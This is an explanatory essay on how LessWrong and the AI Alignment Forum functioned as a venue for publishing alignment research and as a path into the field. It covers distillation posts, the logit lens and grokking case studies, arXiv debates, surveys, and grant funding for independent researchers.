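The evidence on whether explanatory posts earned credit on LessWrong and the Forum is mixed. The Forum's beta users had been somewhat more interested in new research than in explanations. Wentworth's original post has 133 karma on LessWrong, while Khoja's has 41. But *Finite Factored Sets in Pictures*, an illustrated explanation from December 2022, had 174 karma in the list of linking posts on a later copy of *Call For Distillers*, and Larsen and Lifland's overview had more than 400. An unknown author could evidently earn a reputation by explaining other people's work, at least among readers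 who voted.

### Learning by explaining

It was less clear whether distilling prepared people for original research. Wentworth described it as a common first step. He believed Xu had started distilling in order to do technical research later, and by the end of 2021 Xu was Christiano's colleague at the Alignment Research Center. One researcher had spent his first few months in the field writing unoriginal explanations and called it a great way to learn. He also thought distillation overlapped with original research, since someone who tries to explain a result may find a mistake in it. *The Benefits of Distillation in Research* likewise argues that revisiting earlier work can suggest new ways to look at a problem. Other readers saw distillation more as an alternative career for people who were unlikely to do very effective research themselves. These are opinions and individual experiences,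 and nobody seems to have compared people who distilled with people who went straight to their own problems.

The explanations this practice produced were often of little use to anyone else. *How to get people to produce more great exposition* (2022) criticized both Wentworth's post and the contest for assuming that encouragement or money would be enough to produce good explanations. Its author believed that hardly anyone knew how to reliably explain things well and that the skill was hard to learn alone, so the likely result was a lot of mediocre explanations. Mentors could teach the skill, but only to a few people at a time, so the author wanted researchers to systematically study what makes an explanation work. One commenter agreed that most distillations on the site, including many of their own, had been useful exercises for the writer but "completely useless for most other people."

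A reader who later looked back at Wentworth's post had a similar impression, finding some of the distillations that followed it great but many disappointing. The reader had started to wince at the word "distillation" in a title. Learners had reasonably written explanations to understand something and then published them, which made good distillations harder to find.

Wentworth agreed with the criticism and no longer thought his post had addressed the main obstacle. He still saw a case for paying people to explain research. He thought funders should find it unusually easy to identify the few who are very good at it, because even non-expert readers can judge the results.

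## The forum as a place to publish research

A distillation succeeds if readers understand the original idea, but a new result needs more than that. Scientists usually publish new results in a journal or, in machine learning, at a conference, and publication there has four functions. It dates a claim, so that everyone can see who made it first, and spreads it to people who might use it. It certifies the work through peer review, in which assigned experts assess a paper before the journal or conference accepts it. It also archives the work so that people can find and cite it years later.

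A post on the AI Alignment Forum performed the first two functions well for readers of the two sites, because it carried a date and its automatic copy on LessWrong reached a wider audience the same day. It did much less outside the sites. A consultant who had prepared evidence summaries for government and industry recalled almost always leaving out anything that Google Scholar and the publication databases did not list, which would have ruled out most Forum posts. Authors could also revise a post at any time, so some of its text could be newer than the date at the top.

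The forum was weakest at certifying research. A post's acceptance meant that at least one member or administrator thought it worth reading, but nobody had the job of checking it, and people disagree about whether votes certify quality. The AI Alignment Forum team hoped the site would become "the archive and library of the field." It has kept the posts online, but not everything they depend on. For example, one post from 2020 came with a notebook of code for readers to run, and a reader later reported that changes to an outside software package had affected the notebook.

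### The case for a forum over journals

The LessWrong team thought a forum suited a young field better than journals did, though it accepted that journals and conferences might once have been the best way to get researchers talking and working together. A well-designed website could publish work immediately, let many readers rate it, and give everyone a link to share. The team expected this to help alignment researchers develop good standards and methods, which they did not yet have. Newcomers would also find the research and discussion of it in one place.

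The lack of agreed standards is a reasonable argument for publishing on a forum. Reviewers judge a paper by what the field already accepts as a good question and a good method. If researchers still disagree about both, a rejection may only show which side the reviewer is on. On a forum, researchers have that disagreement in public, after the work has appeared.

Krueger's *Publish or perish* (2023) urged alignment researchers to make their work legible to academics. In the comments, a former neuroscientist who had started publishing on LessWrong argued for publishing on forums. The commenter wrote that experts in neuroscience discuss journal articles in private, and that waiting for their reviews slows everyone down. According to the commenter, somebody had proposed a system like the Forum's for neuroscience in about 2003, but neuroscientists were too attached to their habits to switch. They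 regarded rigor as a separate matter, and suggested tags to distinguish long, careful work from quick write-ups.

This comparison assumes that posts get discussed. A journal editor has to find reviewers for any paper the journal seriously considers, while a post may get none, as happened with Murphy's. The Forum was faster, but an unknown author could not count on it for a review.

### What researchers published where

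In *Understanding AI alignment research*, Kirchner, Smith and colleagues (2022) compared the Forum with arXiv, a free server for preprints, which are papers released without waiting for peer review. They collected the Forum's 2,138 posts on 21 March 2022, excluding event announcements, and used 28,252 LessWrong posts as a baseline. They also gathered 707 alignment papers from arXiv, starting with an existing 2020 bibliography and adding newer papers by hand.

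To sort the Forum posts and papers by subject, they gave the title and abstract of each to a language model called SPECTER. If a post had no abstract, they used its first two to five paragraphs. SPECTER turns a text into a list of 768 numbers, **x**, and gives similar lists to texts on similar subjects. A standard method called *k*-means then divides the lists into *k* groups, each with a center **m**, so as to make the total squared distance

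Σ ‖**x** − **m**‖²

as small as possible, where **m** is the center of the group that **x** belongs to. Kirchner and colleagues chose five groups. They named them after looking at who wrote most in each, and then checked the names against the commonest words.

| Group | Subject | Articles | Where most appeared |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alignment foundations | Formal and conceptual groundwork | 988 | Forum |
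| Value alignment | What people want and how to build systems that respect it | 670 | Forum |
| Tool alignment | Systems that turn an input into an output, such as language models | 593 | arXiv |
| Agent alignment | Systems that act in an environment | 567 | arXiv |
| AI governance | Politics, economics and ethics of advanced AI | 383 | Forum |

The sizes are approximate, since they add up to 3,201, which is 356 more than the number of posts and papers combined. Kirchner and colleagues acknowledged that the number of groups was also partly subjective. But SPECTER did not use the authors' names, and different people still dominated different groups, so the division probably reflects real differences. Theory mostly went to the Forum and applied work to arXiv, which fits the administrator's comment to Hase that work on agent foundations had fewer outlets elsewhere.

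Most authors had written fewer than five articles across the two sites, while six had written more than 60. To measure this inequality within each group, Kirchner and colleagues used the Gini coefficient,

*G* = Σᵢ Σⱼ |*x*ᵢ − *x*ⱼ| / (2*n*²*x̄*),

where *n* is the number of authors, *x*ᵢ is how many articles author *i* wrote, and *x̄* is the average. It is 0 if everyone writes the same amount and approaches 1 if one person writes everything. With nine authors of one post each and a tenth author of 41, it would be 0.72. A few people wrote a disproportionate share of the foundations group. Stuart Armstrong alone had 154 articles there, and the top five authors had up to 45 percent of the total, depending on how often they wrote together. One of those five used the pseudonym "Diffractor," so a person could become a leading contributor without giving a name, let alone a university. For everyone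 else, one or two posts was a normal record.

Forum posts usually had a single author, and almost none had five or more, whereas some arXiv papers had over 60. This was partly because the Forum did not let all users list co-authors until 2019. Kirchner and colleagues also suspected that people who wanted to publish quickly avoided large collaborations. They thought this preference for speed scattered research across posts, notes, talks and chats, which made it hard for newcomers to find their way around. One account they cited was by the Finnish data scientist who had failed to form a view on AI safety.

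Kirchner and colleagues found that alignment papers on arXiv had increased about as fast as Forum posts. Their first graph seemed to show papers falling sharply after 2019 while posts kept increasing, but they suspected that their collection, which they had built on a bibliography from 2020, had missed recent papers. They trained a classifier to distinguish alignment papers from other papers that alignment papers cite, then ran it on arXiv's AI section. It found 4,621 more alignment papers, and the fall disappeared when these were included.

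The original data had three Forum posts for every arXiv paper, but the corrected data had about two and a half papers for every post. The true ratio is probably somewhere in between, because the classifier would score an alignment paper above a non-alignment paper only about 75 percent of the time. The groups changed little after the additions, so the split between theory and applied work is more reliable than any estimate of how much research appeared on the Forum.

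### The logit lens, a post that stayed a post

Some posts entered the formal literature even though their authors never turned them into papers. *interpreting GPT*, by the pseudonymous writer nostalgebraist (2020), described a simple way to look inside GPT-2, an OpenAI language model that predicts the next token (a word or part of one). The version the post examines has 48 layers, and each layer produces a list of 1,600 numbers, **h**, for every position in the text. After the last layer, the model multiplies **h** by a matrix *W* to get a score, or logit, for each of 50,257 tokens. The softmax function then turns these scores into probabilities.

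The logit lens applies this last step early. For any layer *n*, after some rescaling of **h**, it calculates

*p*ₙ = softmax(*W* **h**ₙ),

which is roughly what the model would predict if it had to stop there. When GPT-2 read the words "GPT-3, an aut," a middle layer favored "oreceptor" as the continuation, and later layers changed this to the correct "oregressive." The early layers often gave nonsense, but by the middle of the model there was usually a fair guess, which the later layers refined.

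Two readers suggested in the comments measuring how far each layer was from the input as well as from the output. nostalgebraist made the new plots, added a section and credited both readers, writing that the result arguably cleared up some of the confusion at the end of the original post. Another reader asked, "Are these known facts? If not, I think there's a paper in here."

They were partly known, because a paper on BERT, another language model, had used essentially the same technique a few months earlier. nostalgebraist had written that the observation was new as far as they knew. A later commenter pointed out the paper and advised people to cite both. A peer reviewer might have caught this before publication, but the correction came late and in a comment, where somebody looking for a reference could easily overlook it. At least one later paper still credits nostalgebraist with introducing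 the technique, and some university course material traces it to "an anonymous blog post." The post seems to have received much of the credit for the earlier paper's idea, probably because more of the relevant researchers read it.

Academic papers cite the post by author and year, as they would a journal article. *Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens* (2023) tests the logit lens on more models and presents its own method as a refinement of "nostalgebraist, 2020." The logit lens failed to give plausible predictions for BLOOM and GPT-Neo, and on one GPT-Neo model it produced nothing interpretable before layer 21. Different layers may represent the same information differently, so a matrix that suits the last layer can decode an earlier one incorrectly. The tuned lens therefore learns a correction for each layer.

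nostalgebraist had run into something similar. In May 2021 they added a link to a second notebook, which tried the lens on GPT-Neo and other models and included a modified version that helped "dramatically" with some of them. The post therefore had a hint of both the problem and the solution two years before the paper, but a reader would have had to open the notebook to find them. One commenter guessed that this was the LessWrong post that academics cited most, and wished someone had the figures.

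### Grokking, from post to conference paper

Neel Nanda, whose overview of the field had started as a course project, took a post through peer review. In *A Mechanistic Interpretability Analysis of Grokking*, Nanda and Lieberum (2022) investigated grokking, a phenomenon that OpenAI researchers had reported and named. A small model memorizes its training examples and fails on new ones for a long time, then suddenly gets them right. Nanda had left Anthropic and was working independently. Tom Lieberum ran some of the first experiments, and Nanda did the rest.

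The model's main task was to add two numbers and give the remainder after division by 113, much as a clock adds hours and starts again after 12. There are 113², or 12,769, possible questions, and it trained on 30 percent of them. By examining the model's internal numbers, Nanda worked out the method it had learned:

1. It turns the inputs *a* and *b* into sines and cosines of *wa* and *wb*, where *w* = 2π*k*/113 for some whole number *k*.
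2. It combines them using the identity cos(*w*(*a* + *b*)) = cos(*wa*)cos(*wb*) − sin(*wa*)sin(*wb*), and the matching identity for the sine.
3. It scores each possible answer *c* by cos(*w*(*a* + *b* − *c*)), which reaches its maximum of 1 when *c* is correct.

With one value of *k*, some wrong answers would score about 0.998, too close to the correct answer's score of 1. The model adds the scores for five values of *k*, whose waves reinforce one another only at the correct answer.

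The post appeared on 15 August 2022. Nanda soon printed it to a PDF and submitted it to arXiv, where the moderators rejected it as a "Blog post," a type of content they did not accept. He had someone convert it to LaTeX, the typesetting system that most machine-learning papers use, for about $200. The moderators rejected that version too, without giving a reason. In January 2023, arXiv published a much-revised paper by five people, *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability* (Nanda, Chan and colleagues, 2023). ICLR, one of the main machine-learning conferences, accepted it that year and listed it as a "top 25% paper".

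| | Post | Paper |
|---|---|---|
| Authors | 2 | 5 |
| Main subject | The link between grokking and sudden improvements during training | Measurements that change smoothly before a sudden improvement |
| Models checked | Several, though Nanda had not looked exhaustively | Five random starts of the main model, plus other depths, prime numbers and amounts of data |
| Speculation | In the main text, with warnings that it could be "totally wrong" | Some of it in an appendix |

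The post already contained the central finding. Nanda had removed one part of the general method at various points in training and measured how much worse the model did. The damage increased steadily well before the model could answer new questions, which suggests that it was building the general method while it still seemed only to be memorizing. Nanda and colleagues made this the main argument of the paper. They divided training into three stages, in which the model memorizes, then forms the general method, then discards what it memorized, and the sudden improvement comes only in the third. They also showed that removing the five key frequencies reduced the model to guessing, while removing the other 95 percent of frequencies slightly improved its performance.

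Readers of the post had also done some reviewing. One noticed that a sentence had "low" where Nanda meant "high," which reversed its meaning, and Nanda corrected it. Another argued that sudden improvements were a side effect of AdamW, the training algorithm Nanda had used. The reader reasoned that if a model could either memorize with 100 weights or find a general solution with one, AdamW would first memorize and later collapse to the general solution. The reader tested this in January 2023, saw no such jump, and put a retraction above the original comment, so the objection and the test can both still be read there.

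Reviewing his own work in a later comment on *A Mechanistic Interpretability Analysis of Grokking*, Nanda was unsure whether peer review had been worthwhile, and he found academic conventions tedious. He thought the process had made the writing, ideas and experiments much better, but gave most of the credit for that to Lawrence Chan, who did nearly all the work of adapting the paper. It had also made the research seem more legitimate and easier to cite. But he guessed that this accounted for less than half of the work's effect in drawing people into interpretability, and thought going viral on Twitter had mattered much more.

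The post still has some uses that the paper does not. It suggests that beginners train a model to subtract instead of add and try to repeat the analysis, and at the time it also advertised for an intern. A note in the post now sends readers to the paper, a conference publication they can cite. The logit lens can still be cited only as a post.

### Should posts also go on arXiv?

Nanda's two rejections became evidence in a debate that began on LessWrong later in August 2022. One researcher argued that many Forum posts could easily go on arXiv too. Google Scholar would then list them, more people outside alignment would read them, and citations would bring further readers. Authors would also have a firmer claim to their ideas, since academics might not credit ideas published only in a post. The researcher suggested submitting Ngo's *AGI Safety from First Principles*, Cotra's draft report on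 AI timelines and perhaps the report on eliciting latent knowledge, but not most posts. Submitting could take less than an hour if a post already looked like a paper.

Many replies were about whether posting to arXiv was really so quick. Dan Hendrycks, who strongly supported putting the best work there, suggested that work that had taken less than 300 hours probably did not belong on the site. He warned that moderators had told professors to expect rejection for papers at the level of a Stanford student project, and that a first research project usually would not be good enough. By that standard, almost nothing newcomers posted on LessWrong was suitable for arXiv.

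Others had kept rough records of their time. Issa Rice estimated that writing a post on why people work on agent foundations took less than 20 hours, excluding reading and thinking done for another project. Turning it into a preprint took Rice 89 hours and David Manheim, who had pushed for the conversion, another 20 to 60, so the conversion took at least five times as long as writing the post. Some of that time went into additional material and references that improved the work, and some into margins and diagrams. A paper on Goodhart's law, the tendency of a measure to stop working once people aim for it, took Manheim and others about 100 hours beyond the original post. It had seven citations in its first year and about 50 afterwards, and Manheim considered the effort worthwhile.

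Getting a paper onto arXiv could also depend on who submitted it. First-time authors may need an endorsement from someone who has already published there, though a university email address can be enough. A mathematician with 28 papers on the server usually needed less than 15 minutes to submit one. One commenter claimed that the moderators disliked independent researchers without a doctorate, but Manheim had submitted work without an affiliation and had no trouble, even with a paper he now called "poorly researched garbage." arXiv accepted his paper but not Nanda's, so acceptance was at best weak evidence of quality.

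The disagreement about audience was harder to settle. One reader thought arXiv added little except status, because anyone searching for an AI safety topic would find the Forum first. That may be true of people who already know the field's vocabulary. The consultant who had prepared evidence summaries was a counterexample, as were writers of machine-learning papers who preferred to cite something that looked like research.

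The argument resumed in 2023 under *Publish or perish*. An alignment researcher who worked on neuroscience and had published no peer-reviewed alignment papers in two years of full-time work objected that, for some people, getting results into a machine-learning conference would at least halve the other valuable work they did. This researcher contacted neuroscientists directly, and had met authors who said that hardly anyone except their collaborators and reviewers had read their papers closely.

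Manheim replied that researchers were making the wrong calculation. Suppose an academic version costs *c*, benefits its author by *b* and benefits everyone else by *B*. An author who considers only personal benefit will write it if *b* > *c*, but the field gains whenever

*b* + *B* > *c*.

Many unwritten papers would fall between the two. The neuroscience researcher answered that jobs and grants already reward a publication record more than actual progress. The research an author gives up to write a paper would also have benefited other people, so *c* is also larger than the author's own loss. Nobody had figures for either quantity.

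Manheim also pointed out that the researcher had a PhD and was unusually energetic about contacting people. Someone early in their career, he argued, would find it hard to be taken seriously without a record that outsiders could assess, and someone who had never written a paper could not judge how much effort it would take. He recommended starting with a preprint, which offered many of the benefits without the work of peer review, though also without much of the feedback.

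### Posts, preprints and conferences in 2025 and 2026

About two years after *Publish or perish*, a reader looking back at it thought the field had since moved significantly towards academic publication. It is hard to say how far this had gone by 2026, because the count by Kirchner and colleagues stops in 2022. The posts that link to *interpreting GPT* give some idea for one subject, interpretability. About 20 of them date from 2025 or the first seven months of 2026. Some have the titles of formal papers, such as *AuditBench: Evaluating Alignment Auditing Techniques on Models with Hidden Behaviors*, and one from March 2026 is explicitly about a group of papers. Others describe small experiments, including one that tried to find out how a language model multiplies.

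Interpretability researchers, at least, seem to use LessWrong to announce finished papers and to share work that is too small or rough for a paper. A preprint gives other researchers a fixed version to cite, since arXiv numbers and dates each revision. A conference adds peer review but takes extra work.

Long conceptual work is still awkward to place. One researcher hired someone to turn a series of posts on brain-like AGI into a PDF, but arXiv rejected it without explanation. The researcher thought the moderators might have disliked the single-column layout, the casual tone and funny pictures, or the unusual mix of disciplines. The PDF went on OSF, another public repository, instead.

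## How many researchers entered the field this way

Nobody seems to have counted the alignment researchers who started out on LessWrong or the AI Alignment Forum. It is also unclear whom to count, because people could hear about alignment on the sites, learn to do research there, or get a grant or job because of what they had posted. Many people would have done only one of these there. For example, a student could hear about alignment from a friend, learn the basics from the Forum's sequences, and find a job through a university supervisor.

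People can report in a survey where they first heard of alignment. It is harder to show that someone learned to do research from a website, since most people learn from several sources at once and may not remember which one helped. Showing that posts led to a grant would require knowing what the grantmakers read and whether they would have decided differently without it.

### Where people first heard of the ideas

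Rethink Priorities regularly surveys members of the effective altruism movement, which counts alignment among its causes, about how they first heard of the movement. *EA Survey 2019* already showed a clear decline in LessWrong as a source. *EA Survey 2020* found that, of the people who got involved that year, 17.1 percent had first heard of the movement from someone they knew, 16.5 percent from the careers-advice organization 80,000 Hours and 15.2 percent from podcasts. *EA Survey 2022* again found that LessWrong had become less common as a source, while personal contacts led with 22.6 percent.

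These surveys asked about effective altruism, not alignment. Someone who read about AI risk on LessWrong for years and then heard of effective altruism from a friend would be counted under personal contact. LessWrong's share could also have fallen while the number of people it introduced stayed the same, if other sources introduced more. But the site was evidently not the main way into the wider movement between 2020 and 2022.

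It had also missed many researchers outside the movement. According to *Analysis of AI safety surveys for field building insights*, which compares several surveys, Vael Gates interviewed close to 100 researchers about AI safety, and only 39 percent had heard of AI alignment.

### What people thought had helped them

In late 2020, 217 people answered an Open Philanthropy survey about what had most helped them to do valuable work. *Open Phil EA/LT Survey 2020* (Rose, 2021) describes them as people doing, or interested in, work to improve the long-term future. Some worked on technical AI research and others on policy, community-building or general research. The survey was by invitation, and Rose explains that most invitations went to people whom Open Philanthropy or its advisors knew and expected to have especially valuable careers.

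Respondents rated 34 organizations, bodies of writing and meeting places. "Slightly helped" was worth 1 point, "helped" 3 and "helped a lot" 10, with matching negative values for anything that had hindered them. Rose weighted each person's answers by Open Philanthropy's rough estimate of how valuable their career would be. The total for an influence was

Σ *w*ᵣ*v*ᵣ,

where *v*ᵣ is the rating from respondent *r* and *w*ᵣ is that respondent's weight. One enthusiastic answer therefore counted as much as ten mild ones from people with the same weight. Rose also used three other measures, such as how often people mentioned an influence without prompting, and recommended giving all four about equal weight.

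Rose places LessWrong in a "second tier" with OpenAI and the Center for Applied Rationality, which runs workshops on reasoning. These three matched the top group on some measures but did worse on others. The top group included 80,000 Hours, local and university groups, and the writings of Eliezer Yudkowsky. The survey asked about Yudkowsky's writings separately from LessWrong, where he had published much of his work. Counting the two together would have made the site look more important.

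Rose also divided the credit by type of influence. When Rose used the survey's free-text answers to include conversations with particular people, those conversations received about three times as much credit as all groups and discussion platforms combined.

| Type of influence | Share among the 34 listed influences | Approximate share with conversations included |
|---|---|---|
| Organizations | 60–70% | 40% |
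| Conversations with specific people | Not included | 30% |
| Books, blogs and other writing | 20–30% | 15% |
| Groups and discussion platforms | 10–20% | 10% |

The last column comes from only one of the four measures. It fits Hubinger's view that newcomers need somebody to talk to, but it does not completely separate conversations from forum posts, since a conversation may begin with a comment on a post.

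The main problem with using this survey for 2020 to 2022 is that it closed in November 2020. Rose thought most of the influences it recorded had acted between 2015 and 2018, and the median respondent had first come across effective altruism or related ideas in 2015, three years before the Forum opened. The results are therefore mostly about the older LessWrong and the first years after its relaunch. Open Philanthropy ran a similar survey in 2023, with about 350 respondents. One of its grantmakers, who had worked on its grants to the organization behind the two sites, considered the two surveys good evidence that LessWrong and the Forum had influenced many careers in AI safety. The grantmaker also warned that the surveys were poor at detecting harm, and that the same discussions might have taken place on another platform without these sites.

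AI Safety Support's survey of early 2021 was open to anyone interested in AI safety, so it included many people who had not yet entered the field. *Analysis of AI safety surveys for field building insights* compares respondents from industry with those from academia. 89 people from industry and 31 academics answered the question about what would help them. The academics were much more interested in reading lists, overviews and project ideas, all of which the two sites offered. The people from industry were more interested in jobs, internships, fellowships and ways to signal their ability to employers, and, to the analyst's surprise, they were more worried about funding. Most of what they wanted depended on an employer or a grantmaker rather than a website.

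The strongest claim that the sites taught people comes from Lightcone Infrastructure, which runs both. In its 2024 appeal for donations, *(The) Lightcone is nothing without its people*, Habryka writes that in 2017 a person could hardly learn enough from public material to contribute to alignment, or would have needed more than 200 hours. By 2020, he thought, 20 to 30 hours with the best LessWrong posts gave many people a workable start. He had an interest in saying so, but he also quotes researchers who worked elsewhere, including Rohin Shah, who wrote in 2020 that the Forum had improved the field's teaching materials "from 0.1 to 3 out of 10."

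### Wentworth's guide to independent research

John Wentworth's *How To Get Into Independent Research On Alignment/Agency* (2021) gives the fullest description of how posting could lead to an income. Wentworth was 29, expected to make about $90,000 that year, and chose his own research problems. He published most of his work on LessWrong and the Forum. He wrote the guide for people with technical training who wanted to do the same, and acknowledged that others might prefer to find a mentor or join an organization.

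Wentworth thought that alignment researchers did not yet agree on how to think about their subject. He compared them to writers on optics before Newton, who each had to build the field again from its foundations. A newcomer was therefore free to try something new but had to explain it to people who started from different assumptions. His advice amounts to six steps:

1. Skim the main sequences and posts, to find out which strategies have already failed and to pick up enough jargon to explain a new one. Ask questions and test your own summaries in the comments.
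2. Answer two questions that the mathematician Richard Hamming used to put to his colleagues at Bell Labs: what are the most important problems in your field, and how are you going to solve them?
3. Use knowledge that other alignment researchers lack. Wentworth had drawn on systems biology, economics, statistical mechanics and chaos theory. He warned that an idea needing only programming and some machine learning had probably occurred to somebody already.
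4. Post the plan on LessWrong, along with the intuitions behind it and many examples. Put the examples before the general explanation.
5. Message experienced researchers and ask what they think, because they ignore most posts that do not look promising to them.
6. Apply for a grant.

Wentworth recommended the Long-Term Future Fund as a grantmaker. Habryka, who ran LessWrong, was also one of the fund's managers. Wentworth, summarizing what he had heard from Habryka, wrote that successful applicants for alignment research usually had an application showing that they understood the problem and had a real strategy, which was rare, a recommendation from someone the managers trusted, or a public record of understanding the problem, with LessWrong posts and comments as the central example.

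Wentworth expected most newcomers to rely on their public writing to get funding. Posting a lot would also help them get to know researchers and learn to explain their plans over time. After that, a funding application took about a day to write, and a decision usually came within about a month. He guessed that a large majority of people who could clearly answer Hamming's questions got funding.

This is better evidence that posts could lead to grants than any of the surveys, because it reports what a grantmaker looked for. But it is Wentworth's account of one manager's view, and he made clear that the fund had not endorsed it. He had also received several grants from the fund and knew some of its decision-makers. Habryka had probably read more LessWrong posts than a grantmaker with no connection to the site, and perhaps thought better of them.

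Funding was easy to get at the time. In the comments on *How To Get Into Independent Research On Alignment/Agency*, Wentworth described comparing notes with Hubinger, who evaluated grant applications. They expected to rank applications very differently but to agree on which ones deserved any money. Each thought a project was worth funding if the other had a plausible reason to value it, even a reason he thought was probably wrong, so an applicant only had to show that a plan might be good.

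A reader with a bachelor's degree in AI and enough savings to last about three years had just given notice at work. They asked how to find out quickly whether they suited the field, and proposed spending eight weeks on the problem before applying. Wentworth thought 12 to 16 weeks was more realistic. He advised the reader to write up how they had reached their results, which mattered more than the results, to lower the risk of a mistaken rejection.

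At the end of 2022, the Long-Term Future Fund raised its standard for grants because less money was available. Its *April 2023* (2023) report estimates that the new standard would have ruled out 28 percent of the grants it made earlier in 2022, if its ratings were consistent over time. Some people who got in during 2021 and 2022 would not have got in with the same posts in 2023.

Few beginners seem to have planned to seek a grant, even when money was plentiful. *Analysis of AI safety surveys for field building insights* also covers 61 people who answered a survey about the AGI Safety Fundamentals course. Most intended to look for a job, internship or fellowship next, and many planned to read more or pursue a PhD or another degree. Only two intended to seek funding. LessWrong readers were probably well represented, since the organizers had announced the survey there. The sample is small, though,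 and some of the other 59 may have applied for grants later.

### Three people who tried

Wentworth had already written a fair amount on LessWrong and worked on some problems about agents when he left his job as a data scientist in late 2018. He tried different things for about a year before settling on alignment, and he received his first grant in late 2019. In a comment that Habryka quotes, he recalled that *Embedded Agency* was the first thing he had read about alignment that seemed to raise the right questions. So the sites gave him a set of problems, an audience and a place to publish, but not his technical training. He never went to graduate school, though he wrote that his undergraduate courses had looked much like a PhD program.

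In the comments on *How To Get Into Independent Research On Alignment/Agency*, Steven Byrnes described taking up alignment as a hobby in March 2019, alongside a full-time job and children. He said he had no great qualifications and hoped only to write helpful comments on other people's posts. He wrote an introductory talk, gave it once and tried unsuccessfully to give it again. He then blogged about some original ideas, which turned out to be bad, and spent about a year blogging about different ones.

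In about June 2020, Byrnes began looking for funding to do alignment research full-time. He did not want to move to another city, which ruled out a job at an organization. The Long-Term Future Fund rejected him but told him exactly what was missing. He found the advice hard to follow in the time he had. Meanwhile, people passed his application around, and a few months later a different funder offered him a grant.

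Byrnes's account is good evidence that someone could learn alignment research in public, starting with bad ideas and no position in the field. It is less clear how much his posts helped him get funding. They must have given him something to put in an application, but the offer came because people forwarded that application to one another. They may have forwarded it because they had read his posts, knew him from the discussions, or thought the plan was good.

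The third person did not stay in the field. *I'm leaving AI alignment* (2020) describes four years of attempts to work in alignment by a computer-science graduate in Kagoshima, Japan. The graduate began in 2016 with experiments on interrupting machines that learn by trial and error, and spent a lot of time trying to get a job or internship at an alignment organization. In 2018 they applied to Ought, a research organization, which did not hire them, but they still wrote improvements to one of its programs. Paul Christiano then funded nine months of their work between January 2019 and January 2020.

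During this time they did much of what the Forum's guide would later recommend. From June 2019 they read the Forum's sequences, wrote up 23 possible research projects, chose one related to iterated amplification and ran experiments. They also organized an online writing group. When the money from Christiano ran out, they applied to two funds, including the Long-Term Future Fund, and both rejected them. AI Safety Camp accepted them and picked their proposal for one of its teams, but they could not find money for living expenses during the camp.

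They thought people had treated them well, and they blamed mainly themselves. Their results had not been strong enough for Christiano to continue, and they had not got to know anyone who could have convinced the two funds of their potential. They lived far from the places where researchers met. They knew less mathematics and machine learning than most young alignment researchers, and in later notes they regretted moving from one area to another and not studying the basics first. Their post about leaving became their most popular article on LessWrong.

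Neither the graduate nor Byrnes was willing to relocate. Both wrote about their ideas online, and the Long-Term Future Fund turned both of them down in the same year. But Byrnes had kept his job, so the rejection did him less harm and he could go on writing while he waited. He had also spent a year on one set of ideas. Still, if nobody had forwarded his application, he might have been another person who posted for years and did not get in.

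A grant did not bring much security either. Adam Shimi, another independent researcher, wrote under Wentworth's guide that he received his money through a French nonprofit, which handled the taxes and gave him a proper contract; self-employed people in France had trouble renting a flat or getting a loan. Marius Hobbhahn, who had done independent research alongside a PhD for about a year, wrote in *Some advice on independent research* that he had had some great experiences, but he thought results varied a lot and worried that bad ones would discourage people.

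### Cause and selection

Most of this evidence comes from people who succeeded, and Rose calls this a major limitation of the Open Philanthropy survey. The survey mostly missed people who started towards the field but turned away, and those the community had put off altogether.

A survey of successful researchers alone can't show whether posting on LessWrong helped people enter the field. Suppose that 1,000 people try to enter and 100 become researchers, of whom 60 had posted. If 600 of the original 1,000 had posted, then 10 percent of them succeeded (60 out of 600), as did 10 percent of the others (40 out of 400), and posting made no difference. If only 200 had posted, the success rates would be 30 percent for those who posted and 5 percent for the others. A survey of the 100 researchers would find 60 posters in both cases. Telling the cases apart requires knowing how many people posted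 and did not become researchers, and nobody seems to have collected that number.

Even a large gap would not show that posting had helped, because the people who posted may already have had better chances. Many of those in the survey did. Rose found that 61 percent had studied at one of the world's top 15 universities, 39 percent had a doctorate or were working on one, and 68 percent had studied science, technology, engineering or mathematics. Wentworth wrote his guide for people who already had the technical skills, which he thought probably meant graduate-level education, though not necessarily a degree. Murphy was already an experienced engineer. For people like these, posting may mainly have been a way to show ability they already had, rather than to learn to do research. That would still matter a great deal to someone whom employers could not otherwise assess, which was the problem Hepburn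 had described.

Newcomers were also getting other kinds of help. Hepburn met an average of two new people a week, most of them early in their careers, and introduced them to colleagues and possible mentors. As he explained in *Interviews on Improving the AI Safety Pipeline*, he used to suggest that people apply to the Long-Term Future Fund, but they kept putting it off. He then began asking them to write a draft, which at least got them to read the form, and followed up to see whether they had. If one of these people also posted on LessWrong and later got a grant, it would be hard to tell how much the posts had helped.

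Hubinger said that Alex Zhu's 2018 explanation of Christiano's research agenda was the first thing that made him feel he understood the whole agenda, and that it was probably a major reason he came to work on it. This is fairly specific evidence that a post changed what a researcher worked on, but it does not show that he would otherwise have stayed out of the field.

Wentworth made a much broader claim about a post Yudkowsky published in April 2022, which announced in very bleak terms that MIRI did not expect to succeed. In a remark that Habryka quoted, Wentworth wrote that he would not be surprised if most people who got into alignment over the following year had done so mainly because of the post. He based this on occasional conversations with newcomers. Some had told him they had thought "the MIRI folks were on it," so they had already heard of MIRI and the problem it was working on.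 The post gave them a reason to act, which is a fourth kind of influence that no survey question directly covered.

Wentworth's guide has not been properly tested either. One person who reviewed it for LessWrong found it valuable and accurate as far as they could tell, but ideally wanted to hear from someone who had started independent research because of it. Another had sent it to several people and thought it made the idea of independent research feel more real to them. Neither reported what the guide's readers went on to do.

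A useful comparison would start with everyone who tried. The organizers of AGI Safety Fundamentals, for example, could take all the participants from 2021 and record their degrees, work experience and savings, whether they posted on LessWrong, and what they were doing three years later. The quantity of interest is

P(researcher | posted, *X*) − P(researcher | did not post, *X*),

where *X* stands for everything relevant that was already true of a person when they began. If people with similar backgrounds did equally well whether or not they posted, the sites probably helped less than the success stories suggest. But the records would not include determination, which leads people both to post and to keep applying for jobs.

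Random assignment would deal with that problem better. When the LessWrong team began offering feedback on drafts in 2021, it could have chosen at random which newcomers received it and then followed both groups. Any large difference between them would have been due to the feedback. To find out whether posts led to grants, a fund could give some of its evaluators an application with links to the applicant's posts and others the same application without the links. The fund would then learn, without waiting three years, how many of its decisions depended on what people had written on LessWrong.

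## The criticism that the forum was insular

Steven Byrnes got a grant after people passed his application around, while the graduate in Kagoshima knew nobody who could have vouched for them. Personal connections matter so much in this field that it is easy to call it insular, but the word covers several complaints that need different evidence. Critics have said that the AI Alignment Forum turned away capable people, that its authors ignored relevant research done elsewhere, that outsiders could not follow the posts, and that the same few people funded, employed and judged one another. Any of these could be true without the others. For example, a forum open to everyone could still publish posts that most people cannot follow.

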